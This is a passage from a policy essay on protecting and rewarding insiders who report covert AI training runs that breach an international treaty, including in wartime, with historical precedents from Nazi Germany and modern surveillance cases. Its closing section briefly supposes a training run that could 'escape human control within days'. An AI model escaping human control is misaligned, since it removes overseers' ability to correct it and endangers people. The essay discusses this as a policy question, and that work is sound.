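The greatest weakness of any asylum scheme is that a government can punish the people an insider leaves behind. These include colleagues, whom no visa programme admits. In *The President to the Under Secretary of State (Smith)* (1953), a letter published by the State Department, President Eisenhower predicted that few pilots would follow Lieutenant No, because Communist governments punished people by torturing their families. Lieutenant No's father was dead and his mother had already reached South Korea,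 but North Korea still executed five of his comrades, including his best friend, according to a flight instructor who defected two years later.

Governments have sometimes protected an insider's family by moving them first, as the CIA did for Chang Hsien-yi and Ukraine did for Kuzminov. A treaty body could pay for such moves, starting with insiders already posted abroad with their families. But a state that expects trouble can stop relatives from travelling. Most insiders would be better off not having to leave. If the treaty body keeps the insider's name secret and can confirm the report by other means, the insider can stay at work and the family remains safe. Asylum would then protect the insider if the name got out, and the offer may make insiders more willing to report even if nobody ever uses it.

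Insiders who escape also fear their own government's agents. Kuzminov died in a NATO country, months after a Russian state television report claimed that operatives had orders to kill him (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Former Ukrainian official found dead in same Spanish complex*, 2025). Such broadcasts are presumably aimed at other pilots considering the same offer. The United States is not completely safe either. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Russian intelligence had tried to find and kill Aleksandr Poteyev, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for the CIA, in Florida.

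However, most of the well-known defectors survived. Chang has lived in the United States since 1988, and Lieutenant No became an aeronautical engineer and died in Florida at 90. The US Marshals Service says it has never lost a protected witness who followed its rules, though its witnesses are usually hiding from criminals rather than an intelligence service. Kuzminov had left the country that was protecting him. A treaty body could reduce the danger by making lasting protection part of the reward and by replacing one large payment with a monthly income that depends on following security advice. It could not remove the danger, and it should tell insiders so before they decide.

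### Invented reports and bought citizens

Rewards and asylum also attract liars. The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to gain asylum, and the SEC says that two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than the chance that one succeeds, so a well-staffed office can handle many. This is a good argument for the SEC, which can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but a weaker one for a treaty body that a state at war will not let in.

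An enemy can also exploit a reward offer. In 2022 Ukrainian operatives offered Russian pilots large payments to defect with their aircraft. Russia's security service found out and took part in the negotiations to gather information. Ukrainian investigators later said the operation had helped Russia aim a missile strike at the Kanatove airfield, which killed a Ukrainian commander and wounded 17 people. The investigators charged a former intelligence officer, who denied responsibility.

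The treaty body can limit the incentive to fabricate reports by paying for information it can check. For example, an insider might supply the serial numbers of chips that the manufacturer shipped to one company but the government never declared. Those numbers would be much harder to make up than a story about a training run, though a spy at the manufacturer could also obtain them. The treaty body should also decide on asylum separately from the reward, based on the danger the person faces, so that a modest and accurate report earns the same protection as a sensational one. Tying protection to how important the information seems would give frightened people a strong reason to exaggerate.

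The last objection is that rewards let one state buy another's citizens. American officials worried about this even when rewarding enemy pilots. A note to *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) records a general feeling at the State Department that paying for aircraft "negated ideological motivation". Two days after Lieutenant No landed, the Joint Chiefs withdrew the reward and offered to return the plane.

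Some officials wanted the pilot, Lieutenant No, to refuse the money publicly and secretly accept an education and part of the sum. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Allison) to the Department of State*, Allison (1953), the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned that this plan would make the United States look ridiculous if anyone found out, and recommended paying the reward quietly. Lieutenant No eventually received the money. A government trying to discredit an AI whistleblower would use any payment against them, and a secret payment would look worst.

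The accusation would be harder to sustain if the treaty body published its scale of rewards in advance, paid from a common fund and treated insiders from every member state alike. An American engineer could then claim the same sum as a Chinese one, under terms both governments accepted when they joined. States might accept such a scheme more readily if it only replaced lost earnings, but smaller payments would attract fewer people.

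Unlike a defecting pilot, who brings one aircraft, an AI researcher brings skills that the host country could use for years. If Chinese researchers who reported violations all settled in California, Beijing could fairly complain that the treaty was helping a rival recruit its best people, and Washington would say the same if American researchers moved to Shenzhen. A neutral country without a large AI industry would be a better host because it would have less to gain from the researcher's knowledge, but it might also be less able to protect the researcher from a determined intelligence service.

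## Can a reporting channel stay open during a war?

Money and asylum matter only to an insider whose report gets through. The engineer has to learn of the violation, reach a recipient, convince that recipient, see someone act on the report, and survive. War makes every step harder, and the effects multiply. Suppose each of the first four steps has a 60% chance of success in peacetime. The chance that all four succeed is then about 13%. If war lowers each chance to 40%, the combined chance falls below 3%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how several obstacles can together close a channel that none of them would close alone.

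### Does the treaty still apply?

If the outbreak of war ended the treaty, the engineer's government could train any model it liked and there would be no violation to report. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, leaves open in Article 73 what happens to a treaty when states start fighting. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted 18 articles on this question, but governments have not turned them into a binding convention.

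Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* gives the core rule that a war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between the states at war. The rule does not go as far as presuming that the treaty continues. A lawyer would first look for wording in the treaty about war, then interpret the rest of the text in the ordinary way, and finally weigh the treaty's subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the war. The articles also list 12 kinds of treaty that will probably continue, including those on human rights, the environment and the founding of international organisations, but not those on arms control.

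An AI treaty could partly qualify because it would create a treaty body. It would be more likely to survive a war if it had many members. If a hundred states have joined and two are fighting, the other ninety-eight still have an interest in the limits. A cap agreed only between the United States and China would have no neutral party to defend it.

A state under attack has a stronger argument for setting the cap aside. Article 14 lets it suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its right of self-defence, and a government could argue that it needs a larger model to resist the invader. Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty for its own benefit, but Caflisch explains that this depends on the UN Security Council identifying the aggressor. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a finding that they are the aggressor.

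Secrecy weakens a government's case, however. Under Article 9, a state that wants to suspend or leave a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties or the treaty's official depositary, and the other parties may object. Without a notice, the treaty continues to apply. A government that privately decides the cap no longer binds it and then exceeds it is therefore still violating the treaty. The engineer may not know whether the government has sent a notice, but the treaty body would.

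The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a state withdraw lawfully if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but the state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that wanted to finish a training run during a war would therefore have little reason to withdraw lawfully.

Recent cases suggest that a treaty can survive after its inspections stop. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, although the two countries were not at war. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left within weeks. Iran remained a party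 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Iranian scientist could still have reported a breach, but inspectors could not have visited the site to check the report.

Negotiators could reduce the doubt by stating in the treaty that the reporting clause continues in wartime. The commission's articles give effect to such wording, and in *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) the US Supreme Court included rules about what states must do during a war in its list of treaty provisions that survive the outbreak of war. The wording would also make it harder for a government to suspend only the reporting clause while keeping the popular parts of the treaty.

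### Messages out of Nazi Germany

The closest wartime precedents come from Germans who informed an enemy or a neutral state. They had no treaty channel because no international body was checking German weapons when they acted.

Hans Ferdinand Mayer directed a communications laboratory at the electrical company Siemens. On a business trip to Oslo in early November 1939, he borrowed a typewriter from his hotel and wrote to the British embassy in Norway, which was then neutral. His letter asked that the BBC change the opening words of its German broadcast if the British wanted his information. After hearing the new words, he sent what historians call the Oslo Report, several pages on German radar, torpedoes, guided weapons and rockets, together with a part from an experimental fuse.

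Fritz Houtermans, a physicist at a private laboratory in Berlin, could not travel so easily. In early 1941 he gave a message to Fritz Reiche, a Jewish colleague who was about to emigrate to the United States, which had not yet entered the war. Reiche memorised the message, which was that German physicists under Werner Heisenberg were working on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, and that the Americans should hurry.

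Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German Foreign Office, carried diplomatic mail to neutral Switzerland in August 1943 and brought secret cables with him. The British embassy in Bern turned him away, and he then went to Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence there. Kolbe had supplied about 1,600 documents by the end of the war and refused payment.

Mayer and Kolbe wanted their own government to lose the war. An AI insider may want their country to win without breaking the treaty, which would make it much harder for them to write to an enemy embassy.

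### Learning of the violation

These men knew so much partly because German secrecy was loose. Mayer learned a lot from colleagues in other firms and offices. He was reliable on electronics, his own field, but greatly overstated the production of a bomber. Kolbe worked for a diplomat who dealt with the armed forces, so he saw cables on many subjects.

A modern covert AI programme could restrict access to files far more tightly. An army at war may also be lawfully training dozens of secret models for targeting, logistics and code-breaking, so an engineer who finds an unlabelled job in the logs has more innocent explanations to rule out before concluding that it is the forbidden run. On the other hand, a wartime government has to recruit quickly and may bring in people it would have rejected in peacetime, as the Manhattan Project did with Klaus Fuchs.

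### Getting a message out

All the German messages depended on someone who could legally cross a border. China has begun to close that route for AI researchers in peacetime. Rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Beijing had reportedly already stopped senior AI engineers from travelling, for fear that Western companies would hire them. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the rules as part of a technology race in which China and the United States accuse each other of stealing AI capabilities. Officials aimed the restrictions at recruiters and smugglers, but they would also stop a whistleblower from leaving.

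Meeting a foreigner in one's own country has also become more dangerous. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), by a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, describes how cameras and AI change the work of intelligence officers. Security services used to need several teams to follow one officer, and they could not search most of the recordings they collected. AI can now identify a passer-by who brushes against a suspected officer and start watching that person at once. It can also search old footage, so a meeting that nobody noticed at the time may lead to an arrest months later.

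Mulligan thinks such a channel has limits. Police cannot check every discarded paper cup in a city for a hidden memory card, but they can check every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer. A treaty body's staff would be similarly exposed, since the host government would know who they were and where they worked. The engineer would be safer leaving a message with someone nobody suspects, but would have to know that such a person existed. Routine visits to a verifier's office would avoid the problem, but only while the government kept sending people there.

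Insiders can also use the internet to report without crossing a border. Since 2022 the CIA has published instructions in Russian for contacting it through the Tor network. It later added videos aimed at Russian officials, instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean, and, in May 2025, two Mandarin videos for Chinese officials. William Burns, then the agency's director, said that its first video on the messaging service Telegram had 2.5 million views in a week. Officials have told reporters that they would not keep making the videos if they did not work. The CIA has not published how many useful sources it gained, and view counts are a poor measure of this because security officers and journalists watch the videos too.

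A secret police force can also set up a false channel. In March 2025 the security company Silent Push described copies of the CIA's website that collected personal details from Russians who wanted to contact the agency. The company thought Russian intelligence was probably responsible. A treaty body's reporting page would be just as easy to copy, and an engineer under wartime censorship might have no safe way to check the address.

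Even a genuine channel can be compromised. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, and later reporting attributed the losses partly to an internet messaging system that Chinese investigators had broken into. A treaty body would probably have less money and experience than the CIA, so an insider would have good reason to ask who had tested its system.

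### Being believed

Mayer's report arrived when British officials expected German tricks. The Admiralty suspected the Germans had planted it, because one person seemed unlikely to know so much about so many weapons. Reginald Jones, a young physicist in British scientific intelligence, found that the technical details made sense and kept his copy. As German equipment turned up during the war, he used the report to work out what might come next.

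Allied officials were also suspicious of Kolbe's documents. They feared that Germany wanted the Allies to transmit the texts in code, which could have helped German codebreakers. British codebreakers resolved much of the doubt by comparing his copies with cables they had intercepted. Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry, warned Moscow in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, but Stalin dismissed the warning with an obscene note.

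A single message from an AI insider might get less attention than Mayer's. Mulligan warns that AI now helps people with no real access to secrets invent convincing reports. Intelligence services guard against this by questioning a source repeatedly over the years. An anonymous engineer with two months until the run ends does not have time for that, and every extra exchange increases the risk that the police will notice.

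Mayer knew from the altered broadcast that the British had received his letter, so no one needed to contact him. A treaty body could similarly confirm receipt by changing an agreed phrase in its weekly bulletin. The engineer could then stop sending the same evidence through riskier routes.

### Getting action, and Article XII

Houtermans's message reached Lyman Briggs, the head of the US government's uranium committee, in April 1941, but had no visible effect. It was also misleading, since the German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and historians still dispute whether Heisenberg was delaying the work. If Briggs had acted on the warning, he would have sped up work on the American bomb. An insider who reports a covert AI programme to a rival may likewise prompt the rival to start its own programme instead of stopping the first.

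Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the report could also lead to an attack. Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They should be a last resort and normally follow sanctions and other pressure, except in emergencies. The attacking state must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

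The treaty's procedure makes a strike easier to authorise than an inspection. The United States or China could veto an inspection, but a strike needs no prior vote, and the Executive Council reviews it only afterwards. Article X protects a whistleblower who supplies "credible information", and Article XII sets a similar standard for the use of force, "credible evidence". An engineer with weak evidence may therefore lose the treaty's protection, but evidence strong enough to secure it may also lead to a strike on the building where they work.

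The drafters reply that states will act against a programme they consider deadly whatever a treaty says, and that open rules make cheating less attractive and strikes easier to restrain. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and stop once the danger has gone. These conditions could prevent some abuse. But if the public statement names a particular hall in a data centre, the police could also use it to work out which employees to question.

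An enemy already at war could treat a data centre that trains military models as a military target without needing Article XII, and a whistleblower's letter would supply the coordinates. The Oslo Report mentioned tests of guided weapons at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. By 1943 the British had much more information about the site, some of it from foreign labourers whom Germany had sent there. The Royal Air Force bombed it that August. Many of the bombs hit the labourers' camp and killed hundreds of them, including some who had helped get information out.

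Inspectors' information can also reach military planners. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it had obstructed UN inspectors, and the targets included headquarters of the security units that guarded Saddam Hussein. A few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on those units. Individuals can become targets too, so an engineer who lists colleagues as witnesses may be giving their names to an enemy. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, according to its ambassador in France.

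No study has measured how much the prospect of an attack on the site deters reports. For most insiders it would probably be a powerful reason to stay silent, because the people who know most about a training run work close to it, and their families may live nearby. Someone who would risk prison to stop a violation might still refuse to risk killing coworkers. Some insiders may accept that risk, as Kolbe evidently did when he drew the Americans a sketch of Hitler's headquarters. Someone who believes that a run could end in human extinction may even want the threat of force behind the report.

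### Sealed and delayed reports

The engineer could reduce the danger by telling the treaty body that an undeclared run of a certain size exists but encrypting its location. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 would let the engineer divide the key among, say, five neutral governments so that any three could rebuild it. The key is the value at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each government receives a different point on the parabola. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two leave every possible key equally likely, so two governments working together would learn nothing about it.

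Once three governments agreed, they could unseal the site's address, check satellite images and press the accused state privately. This would keep the location from that state's enemy as long as all three governments kept it secret. Until they agreed, the treaty body could hardly test the accusation, because the location is what outsiders can check most easily. The draft treaty would also need an exception to its rule that the United States and China receive everything the treaty body learns.

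A simpler option is for the treaty body to hold a report until the engineer has left the country, or until enough other people have seen the same logs to hide the source. A week's delay might be acceptable in a run that lasts two months. Waiting until the end of the war would protect the site from bombing but would let the run finish. The report could still help afterwards, for example by showing negotiators that the government had a model it was required to surrender. The prospect of late disclosure might also deter a government that expects to lose and face questions, but it would have less effect on one that expects to win.

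The parties could also amend Article XII to forbid the use of force based on a whistleblower's report until neutral inspectors have asked to visit and the state has refused. That would restrain countries outside the war that care about their reputation, but not the enemy, which would still know the location. For an engineer whose country is under attack, keeping the location from the enemy is the only one of these measures that deals with the danger directly.

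### Surviving

Mayer, Houtermans and Kolbe all survived the war. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested Mayer in 1943 for listening to foreign radio and criticising the regime, and sent him to a concentration camp, but it never learned about his letters. Soviet intelligence exposed Schulze-Boysen, through no fault of his own, by sending the Berlin addresses of its contacts in a radio message. German codebreakers read the message the following year, and the Nazis executed him in December 1942.

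Russia shows how quickly a modern state at war can expand prosecutions. Its courts convicted 273 people of treason, espionage and related offences in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 in all the years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Memorial's *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total* (2026). The count comes from First Department, a Russian group of lawyers and human rights advocates. The average sentence is nearly 16 years, and the courts have not named about three-quarters of those convicted. Convictions rose from 385 in 2024 to 468 in 2025, according to The Insider's *Russia sets record for espionage and treason convictions in 2025*. Official figures are lower, with 145 convictions for treason alone in 2024, but First Department's founder, Ivan Pavlov, told The Insider that he thinks officials report only about half.

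Few of these people resemble the engineer. About a quarter of those convicted in early 2026 were Ukrainian, and many of the Russians had tried to join Ukraine's forces, damaged railways or sent money. But the cases show how little a court may require to convict someone. EUAA's *Treason*, part of a country report by the European Union's asylum agency, mentions a man who received 13 years for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military. The last known acquittal for treason was in 1999. Since the invasion, trials have lasted less than two months on average, down from more than six. Banks must report suspicious transfers, and the security services can then see them, so a reward paid into an insider's ordinary account could be used as evidence against the insider.

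Scientists have been at risk for longer. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) follows 11 Russian physicists whom investigators accused of treason over 11 years, all in connection with hypersonic flight. Three have died. In May 2026 a court sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82, and Vladislav Galkin to 12 and a half years each. In July a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher detained on a treason charge, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

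The physicists do not appear to have been whistleblowers. Several had worked with foreign institutes, and colleagues at one Novosibirsk institute protested in an open letter that any paper or conference talk could now lead to a treason charge. T-invariant reports that when young researchers asked the security service what was safe, it told them little more than to work well and do nothing bad. One of the accused, Aleksandr Kuranov, testified against at least one other physicist and received seven years, well below the legal minimum. An AI engineer working under such a system would have reason to avoid all foreign contacts, and to fear that a frightened colleague might testify in exchange for a shorter sentence. Arbitrary arrests could also turn loyal scientists against the state, but T-invariant found young researchers leaving science instead.

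### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | Access in wartime | Safety of the insider and colleagues | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy state | Good online, because it is looking for sources | Worst: the gravest charges, and it may attack the site | It can check the report, but others will suspect propaganda |
| Neutral state | Fair: embassies stay open, but police watch them | Better, if it keeps the location secret | Good, if it has its own means of checking |
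| Treaty body | Fair online; poor in person once inspectors leave | Depends on whether the warring states see its files | Best, if it can question the insider and share its findings |
| Press | Poor under censorship; better for foreign outlets | Poor: publication alerts police and enemy alike | Mixed: journalists can seldom verify a training run |
| Domestic official able to stop the programme | Best | Good if the official is honest, very poor if complicit | High, because the official can inspect the records |

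A domestic official is the best choice when the engineer has good reason to think the official did not approve the run. No foreigner needs to learn its location, and the official could stop the run within hours. Such officials are scarce in wartime, because leaders are unlikely to start such an important programme without the agreement of the ministers who could end it. A rival ministry or a parliamentary leader might still object, particularly if the programme is taking chips that the army needs.

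If nobody at home will act, a neutral state has advantages over the treaty body. It can refuse to pass on the location, whereas the draft agreement would not let the treaty body refuse. The law of neutrality, which the International Law Commission's articles leave intact, also gives a neutral government a reason not to help either side's targeting. But a neutral state may do nothing, because a small country that depends on one of the warring states for trade or chips may prefer not to know. The engineer could reduce that risk by writing to more than one neutral state, but would then have to trust more people.

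The treaty body becomes the better choice if its members let it keep a whistleblower's identity and the site's location from the warring states. Its findings would be more credible than one government's, and it could ask the accused state for an explanation without appearing to take sides. The press can help when every official recipient has ignored the report, although the whistleblower would then have to assume that both the police and the enemy will read it.

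The enemy is the easiest foreign recipient to reach, but reporting to it is the hardest choice to justify. It will want the location of the training run, the names of the people involved and the model itself. An insider might still report to the enemy if the run seemed likely to escape human control within days and nobody else would answer. In any other case, the insider would be giving military intelligence to an attacking army that has little reason to use it only to enforce the treaty.
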